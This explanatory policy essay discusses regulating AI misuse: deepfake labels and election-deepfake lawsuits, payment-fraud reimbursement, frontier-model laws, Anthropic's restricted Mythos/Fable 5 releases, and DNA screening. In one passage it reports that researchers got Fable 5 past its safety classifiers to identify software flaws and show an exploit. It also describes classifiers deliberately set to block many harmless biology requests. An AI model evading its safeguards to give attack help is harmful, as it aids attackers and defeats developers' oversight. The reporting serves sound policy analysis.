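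The early evidence on compliance covers what companies have installed. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports, for example, that the developer Zhipu AI's chatbot now displays an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to text that users copy. There seem to be no published data on what share of AI-made posts carry a label in China, the EU or India, and there was no public sign of a fine under Article 50 by early December 2026.

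That share matters because people who intend to deceive have the least reason to comply. A fraudster can run an open-weight model that adds no mark, and can often strip the metadata from a marked picture by taking a screenshot. The EU's personal-use exemption also covers a hobbyist who makes a fake speech at home and posts it. Labelling rules therefore depend heavily on platforms' ability to detect unmarked fakes, and detectors still have trouble with output from models they were not trained on.

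### Do labels change what people believe?

In the largest of the recent experiments, labels had a modest effect. In two rounds in late 2023, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025, *Labeling AI-generated media online*) showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with a misleading AI-made image, either unlabeled or with one of several labels. On average, labels reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first round and 0.25 in the second. If belief follows a bell curve, the second reduction would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile to about the 40th.

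In the first round, labeling a post "Manipulated" cut belief in it by 0.27 standard deviations, while labeling it "AI-Generated" cut belief by 0.14. The other three labels also reduced people's stated willingness to share the post, but "AI-Generated" had no detectable effect on it (a fall of 0.04, well within the margin of error). This is a problem for legislators because a duty to disclose that content is AI-made produces the weaker label. However, a platform can apply the "AI-Generated" label without judging whether the post is true, which it can't do with "Manipulated" or "False".

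Labels may not make written arguments less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, whether or not they were told that an AI had written them, and 92 percent of those shown an authorship label believed it. This is less worrying than it would be for video, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, but a video of a politician taking a bribe is worthless as evidence if no camera recorded it.

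Yet people rely on such videos even after a warning. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the second, participants watched a fictional local official apparently admit to taking a bribe. Of those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 86.5 percent thought he was guilty because of what was in the video. Of those told beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake, 47.1 percent still did. Among people who saw a control version, in which noise drowned out the confession, the figure was 10.4 percent. The warning therefore removed about half of the video's influence.

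Some participants did not believe the warning, but that explains only part of the result. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the official was guilty. These groups are small, and the official was invented. Participants had nothing else to judge him by, so some may have treated the confession as part of the story, as Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. Voters, by contrast, usually know something about a candidate already.

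### The posts without a label

A label on one post can also change how people judge posts without one. Earlier research on fact-checking found that when only some false stories carry a warning, people trust the unmarked ones more because they assume somebody has checked them. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. The effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, according to a summary of that research in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

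Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, looked for similar side effects from AI labels. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Half the posts had AI-made images and half had human-made ones, and each half included both true and false claims. Participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 percent of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1 percent when it was not. But people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims beside unlabelled human-made images, such as an old photograph with an invented caption. They were also more likely to reject true claims with labelled AI images.

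Across all the posts, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The difference was tiny and only just statistically significant, so it is stronger evidence that labels didn't help than that they did harm. An unlabelled AI fake would probably gain credibility as the old photograph did, because viewers can't tell why the label is missing. If so, a law that gets most honest users to label their pictures could make the remaining fakes more convincing.

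Wrong labels also do harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that a genuine video of the official's confession was a deepfake, the share who found him guilty because of the video fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. A politician caught on camera could benefit from such a mistake, or from claiming himself that the video is fake.

### Election deepfakes in American courts

Some American states have gone beyond labels and banned deceptive election content. California's AB 2839, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, applied in the 120 days before an election. Christopher Kohls, one of its challengers, had made a parody advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled it as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

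Federal judge John Mendez blocked the law within weeks. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But the law singled out speech by its topic, and it punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but not fakes that could help one. California therefore had to show that nothing less restrictive would work, and Mendez found that it had not seriously tried fact-checking, public education or its existing laws on defamation and privacy. The law also let anyone who received a fake sue over it, even if it had not harmed them.

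California argued that satirists could protect themselves by adding a disclaimer. Mendez replied that the required text would often fill the whole screen, and that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The EU is more lenient with satire, since Article 50 lets its makers disclose the use of AI without spoiling the work. Another California disclosure law, which requires candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements, stayed in place when Mendez first blocked AB 2839, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

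Mendez also ruled against AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove deceptive posts about candidates when users reported them (Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025)). California appealed in September 2025. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the challengers' brief argues that AB 2655 is overridden by Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for users' posts. No decision on the appeal appeared to be public by early December 2026.

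A court also struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reports. The law punished people who recklessly distributed deceptive advertisements that risked hurting a candidate or changing votes. Judge Shanlyn Park objected that a risk of harm is much vaguer than the actual harm that defamation and fraud laws usually require. The state's expert agreed that teaching people to recognise fakes would help and worried mainly about the expense, but expense is not a good enough reason to restrict speech.

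Minnesota makes it a crime to share a deepfake shortly before an election if the person knows it is fake and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result, so the law doesn't cover people who share a fake in good faith. The law remains in force for now. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it because a state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In a separate challenge by X, a judge rejected the company's Section 230 argument without deciding whether the law violates free speech (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*).

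Minnesota's ban on nudifying has survived its first test in court for a similar reason. The state enacted it on 7 May 2026, and xAI sued on 27 July, five days before it took effect. The court refused to suspend the law, partly because a company that really feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). So neither Minnesota decision shows that the law it left in force is constitutional.

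None of these rulings rests on a direct comparison between political and sexual fakes, but the reasons Mendez and Park gave are much weaker for sexual ones. Criticism of candidates is central to what the First Amendment protects, while a fake nude of a private person usually contributes nothing to public debate. A sexual deepfake law can also protect an identifiable victim who did not consent, without requiring officials to predict how a fake might affect an election.

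The biggest difference is that a correction can undo more of the harm. If a candidate denies having made a speech and voters believe the denial, most of the damage is gone. A woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her gains little by proving it is fake, since they may already have known. For the same reason, a nudifier could label every picture it sells "AI-generated" and still do almost as much harm.

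### Making payment firms pay

Fraud differs from political deception because the victim loses money, which somebody can refund. In an authorised payment scam, the victim sends the money themselves, perhaps because a caller pretended to be a relative or the bank. British banks long had grounds to refuse a refund because the customer had approved the payment, though many joined a voluntary reimbursement scheme in 2019.

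On 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator made reimbursement compulsory for most such payments within the UK, up to £85,000 a claim. The victim's payment firm and the firm that received the money each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless those customers were vulnerable.

Charging the receiving firm is the cleverest part of the rule. That firm opened the fraudster's account and can watch how money moves through it, but before the rule it had little to lose if the money was stolen. Both firms are gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, and having to pay gives them a reason to stop suspicious payments, though they may also delay some honest ones. Websites and phone networks, through which fraudsters find their victims, pay nothing under the rule.

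Figures from the trade body UK Finance show the position around the change.

| Year | Losses | Cases | Share of losses returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £460 million | 232,000 | 62% |
| 2024 | £451 million | 186,000 | 59% |

The rule explains little of the 20 percent fall in cases because it was in force for only the last 12 weeks of 2024. The average loss rose over the same period, from about £2,000 to £2,400. In the first half of 2025, with the rule fully in force, losses were about £257 million, 12 percent more than a year earlier.

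According to the regulator's early figures, firms have returned close to nine tenths of the money lost in claims the rule covers. This share is not directly comparable with the 62 percent for 2023, because UK Finance's totals include payments the rule does not cover, such as transfers abroad.

These figures don't show how much of the fraud involved AI. UK Finance sorts cases by the story the fraudster told, such as a fake investment or a false romance, and a cloned voice could be used in several of these categories. Losses might have risen in 2025 because AI made the stories more convincing, or for unrelated reasons. They might also have risen further without the rule. Asking every claimant whether a voice or video persuaded them would help, but someone fooled by a good clone may never learn that it was fake.

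For the victim, that gap in the data hardly matters. A father who sends £5,000 to a fraudster using his daughter's voice can get most of it back without proving that software made the call, whereas a labelling law helps him only if somebody labelled the call. But the rule protects only individuals, very small businesses and small charities. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters about US$25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. The rule would not have covered those payments even if they had left a London account after it began.

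## What carries over to other dangerous AI capabilities?

Whom the law should target depends on several factors, including how much a user still has to do to cause harm after getting the AI's output. A man who generates a fake nude of a colleague has already done most of the work. A fraudster with a cloned voice still has to persuade somebody to send money, and someone who gets an AI model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon also has more to do before anyone gets hurt.

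### Comparing the three harms

| | Sexual deepfakes | Help with cyberattacks | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a viewer to deter? | Yes | No, only the person who asked | No, only the person who asked |
| Is the harm complete once the output exists? | Largely, though sharing adds to it | Usually not: somebody has to attack a system | No: somebody has to make and release the weapon |
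| Can the provider see the use? | It sees the request but not whether the person consented | It sees the request, but attack and defence look alike | It sees the request, but weapons work can look like medical research |
| How many people must the law deter? | Very many | Many criminals, and some states | Very few, but nearly all of them |
| Can the harm be undone? | Platforms can remove images, but the humiliation remains | Often in part: victims can restore systems but cannot make stolen data secret again | No |

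The row on what the provider can see does not apply to open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

Possession offences don't carry over well, because advice on breaking into a company's network has no audience that pays for it or harms anyone just by reading it. Britain does make it a crime to collect, or view online, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. But that law targets people who might act on what they read, so it is more like charging an attacker early than banning people from watching deepfakes.

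When someone has to act on an AI output before it causes harm, the authorities have more chances to step in. A would-be bioterrorist has to obtain materials, grow a pathogen and release it, and other people may notice at each stage. For cyberattacks, the gap between output and harm is narrowing. A model that runs the attack itself produces both in one step, much as Grok did when it generated images and posted them.

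Deterring users is least reliable for the capabilities that could do the most harm. A law that persuades nine in ten creators of sexual deepfakes to stop may spare most of the victims, but if it deters nine in ten people who want to start an epidemic, the remaining one may still start it. Some of those people may also be willing to die, and those working on a government's weapons programme have no reason to fear another country's police. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

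### Regulate the use or the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that making the model safe, the obvious alternative if users are hard to deter, mostly cannot work. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, starts with phishing, in which a criminal emails people a link to a harmful page. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so the only way to make a model refuse all phishing is to make it refuse to write emails.

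Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biology. They wrote that the information was already online and that most questions a bioterrorist would ask are general questions about biology. They conclude that defences belong mainly where attackers use the outputs, for example in software that scans incoming email. They treat AI CSAM as an exception because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also listed non-consensual sexual images as an exception, but withdrew this when a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether someone has consented. Even so, they consider refusing all nudes a reasonable tradeoff, unlike refusing all emails.

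A year earlier, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made the best-known case for regulating models. It described three problems with the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and abilities spread when others copy, steal or download a model. All three are reasons to act before release, because it may be impossible to withdraw the model afterwards. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement powers that might include licensing.

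Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. Narayanan and Kapoor judged that the open models of early 2024 added little risk in finding software flaws but substantial risk in making non-consensual sexual images. Cullen's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), accepted many of their points but objected to a blanket rule, since some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings.

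The evidence from 2026 supports regulating models more strongly than the evidence from 2024 did. Anthropic's own assessment is that its Claude Fable 5 model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find anywhere else. A developer can benefit from making its product sound powerful, but Anthropic probably believed the warning, because it blocked almost all biology questions at launch, which annoyed paying customers. On cyberattacks, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, called for urgent government action and cited a British government estimate that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every four months.

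Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* takes the other side, arguing that similar alarms about open models in 2019 and 2023 came and went, and that broad restrictions could leave defenders less prepared. Earlier false alarms are a good reason to demand tests of each model, but they are weaker evidence against concern about a model that has already helped find thousands of serious flaws.

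The two sides' remedies differ less than their slogans do. Narayanan and Kapoor want whoever hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it, which would place a duty on providers. They also want early warning of new attack methods so that defenders can prepare. A provider can best give that warning while it still controls who uses the model.

### Laws already in force, and laws about to be

| Target | Law | Status in early December 2026 |
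|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Computer misuse laws in Britain and the United States | In force |
| Attackers | Bans on developing or possessing biological weapons in both countries | In force |
| People who supply hacking tools | Tool offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act | In force |
| Developers | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| Developers | EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | In force |
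| Developers | New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Developers | Illinois's SB 315 | Starts on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Developers | AI LEAD Act, a US bill on liability | Proposed |

The laws on attackers are much older than current AI and apply whatever tools the attacker used. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes it a crime to supply a tool intending it to be used in an attack or believing that it is likely to be. Like the intent tests for nudifiers, this test works better against a seller who advertises to criminals than against the developer of a general-purpose tool.

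The state laws on developers are new, resemble each other, and apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. New York's act defines these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised that computing threshold as arbitrary. Developers above the revenue threshold must register with the state and publish a safety framework, and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). In November the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General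 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

Illinois signed its law on 6 July 2026 and modelled much of it on the other two, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois law is the only one of the three to require yearly independent audits. It does not give injured people a right to sue under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

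These laws target disasters. New York's definition of catastrophic risk starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Grok's 1.8 million sexualised images of women would not count. The definition also treats biological weapons and cyberattacks differently. It covers a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, but for cyberattacks it refers to those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a model that advised a human hacker might fall outside the definition, however large the damage.

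The state laws mainly require companies to plan, publish and report. They do not set a level of danger above which a company must withhold a model. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

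Liability would instead make developers pay after something goes wrong. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue over defective designs or missing warnings. Such a law might work well for ordinary cyberattacks, but it would deter catastrophes only weakly, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it.

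### Letting only defenders in

A developer can also limit who gets a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to large companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 other organisations responsible for important software (Fortune, 2026).

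By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic describes checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws as the new bottleneck, so the number repaired before attackers could find them would be better evidence that the programme worked than the number found.

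Restricting access makes sense for hacking because defenders can use the delay. A bank can repair its software before criminals get a similar model. A woman whose photo is on social media has no comparable way to protect herself, so keeping an image model from the public for six months would mostly postpone the harm. Delay might help with biology too, if governments used it to improve vaccines or ventilation.

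The programme is also small, with some 200 partners, at most 0.1% of the hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals that Anthropic thinks will probably need such tools. The company chose partners whose software many others depend on, so the benefits reach beyond those partners. But a private firm decided who could defend themselves first, and a hospital it passed over could not appeal. Payment firms and web hosts have similar power over their customers, though the stakes are higher here.

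### Three weeks of government control

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which had the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stricter safeguards. Only trusted partners could use Mythos 5. American and British government testers had been trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards for weeks, so the release was not necessarily rash. But outsiders had little way of knowing what had changed since Anthropic's statement.

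The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems meant to detect dangerous requests and outputs. When one of them blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. As a result, someone who gets slightly past the boundary is still far from anything dangerous.

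A filter with a wide margin blocks many innocent requests when nearly every request is innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives a million biology questions a month, ten of them from people planning harm. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the others stops nine dangerous requests and about 50,000 innocent ones. A filter for undressing requests blocks far fewer innocent requests for each harmful one it stops, because harmful requests make up a much larger share of the total. On the image-editing pages that Bouchaud and Semenzin set up, nearly three quarters of requests were sexual.

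On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone. It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Fortune, 2026).

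*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the government's use of export controls an escalation. Export controls restrict a technology based on who receives it. They are a clumsy way to deal with a faulty safeguard, because an American criminal could have exploited the same fault.

Anthropic found in its tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order took a product away from its users without denying attackers much. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) nevertheless supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. The company has an obvious interest in the test findings, but its proposal is sensible and resembles the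 quick appeal that Ofcom's proposed emergency powers would need.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but that also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. It later relaxed other safeguards. In August it rewrote the rules for the biology classifier, and Fable 5 then passed about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model, though virology and drug design stayed off limits. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version can look for software flaws but cannot write code to exploit them.

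Nearly all the public figures on how well the classifiers work come from Anthropic. Anthropic also reported the opinion of American government testers, who agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

### A head start of a few months

A developer's control lasts only until someone else releases a similar model that anyone can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates how long that takes. The institute gave models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. Attacking one of the networks required 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

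GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on the short tasks. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 at the longer end of the 2026 range. The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, so neither estimate shows how soon an open model could break into a well-defended company.

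If the four-to-seven-month lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between August and November 2026. That may be too early, because the institute warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump Mythos Preview made. In July, Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish its weights, scored 32.2 percent overall in British and American tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within six to twelve months.

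As with open image models, a developer that has published a hacking model's weights can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. But an old hacking model loses value as defenders repair the flaws it can find, while an image model from two years ago can still make a convincing fake nude.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that governments can no longer keep such abilities from attackers. That is probably right over a few years. Delaying attackers' access still helps, because attackers who gain these abilities in November can't exploit a flaw that a hospital repaired in May. How much the delay helps depends mainly on how fast organisations install repairs, and a law could require them to do so quickly without regulating AI.

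### Companies that sell DNA and computing power

Building a virus from a written sequence requires physical DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. Like the payment firms that serve nudifiers, these companies could act as gatekeepers.

Many DNA synthesis companies already screen orders. They compare the sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins, check who the customer is, and question or refuse suspicious orders. DNA synthesis fits Kraakman's conditions for a gatekeeper better than most cases involving images do. The company has to read the sequence to make it, so it sees exactly what the customer wants. A legitimate customer can usually show where they work and why they need the sequence.

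The weakness of screening DNA orders is that a customer can go to a company that doesn't screen. Screening has been largely voluntary in Britain and the United States. An industry group whose members screen has said that they account for about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. If payment firms with 80 percent of the market dropped nudifiers, many customers would give up, but a patient bioterrorist needs only one gene synthesis company in the other 20 percent. Laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on site, so a rule also has to cover the makers of those machines.

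Under a 2024 American framework, scientists with federal grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, but in May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise or replace it. A rule tied to grants leaves out private buyers, whom a screening law most needs to reach. A law requiring every supplier to screen would put little burden on honest customers, since few of them order anything dangerous, and it would not require anyone to judge what an AI model might do. Such a law is the clearest example of the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

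Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are less well placed because they know who pays and how much computing each customer uses, but usually not what the customer is doing. They can still notice someone training a frontier model, because very few customers need so many chips. American export rules take advantage of this need for chips by restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and they now also cover some data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. If the rules slow the Chinese developers behind several leading open-weight models, defenders get a longer head start.

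The same rules are nearly useless against a person who uses a finished model. One of the British institute's long simulated attacks cost roughly $85 with a leading closed model, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. No cloud provider could identify an attacker from a bill that small. So chip controls can delay a dangerous ability, and DNA screening can still stop someone who already has the model's advice.

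### When a law cannot learn from its failures

Legislators can correct a deepfake law that is wrong at first. Britain criminalised sharing deepfakes before it criminalised creating them, and South Korea changed its act after a wave of cases in schools. Many women suffered in the meantime, but legislators could see what was happening and respond. Researchers can also count posts, visits and victims to find out whether a change worked.

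Counting rare disasters does not reveal whether a law works. Suppose a country has a 1 percent chance each year of a catastrophic attack using AI, and a new law halves it. The chance of no attack over ten years would be about 90 percent without the law and 95 percent with it. After a decade without an attack, nobody could tell whether the law had worked or had never been needed.

Near misses could supply some of the missing evidence, as they do in aviation, but New York's act may not require enough of them to be reported. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A thief who copied a model but had not yet used it might not trigger a report. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny. Secrecy may protect details that would help attackers, but the state could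 publish the number and type of incidents without revealing them.

The alternative is to act on test results before any disaster, as Anthropic did with biology. But this also turns away some scientists working on treatments. Almost any restriction looks worthwhile if someone imagines a large enough catastrophe, so regulators need to ask how much a particular model adds to what is already available. The order against Fable 5 shows what can happen when they act before they know the answer.

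Most cyberattacks do not need so much caution. They happen every day, insurers and police record many of them, and victims can often recover. A government could require software companies to repair serious flaws within a set time, compare the damage before and after, and adjust the deadline. An attack that shut down a power grid for weeks would be closer to an epidemic, and it would be poor policy to wait for the first one to learn from it.
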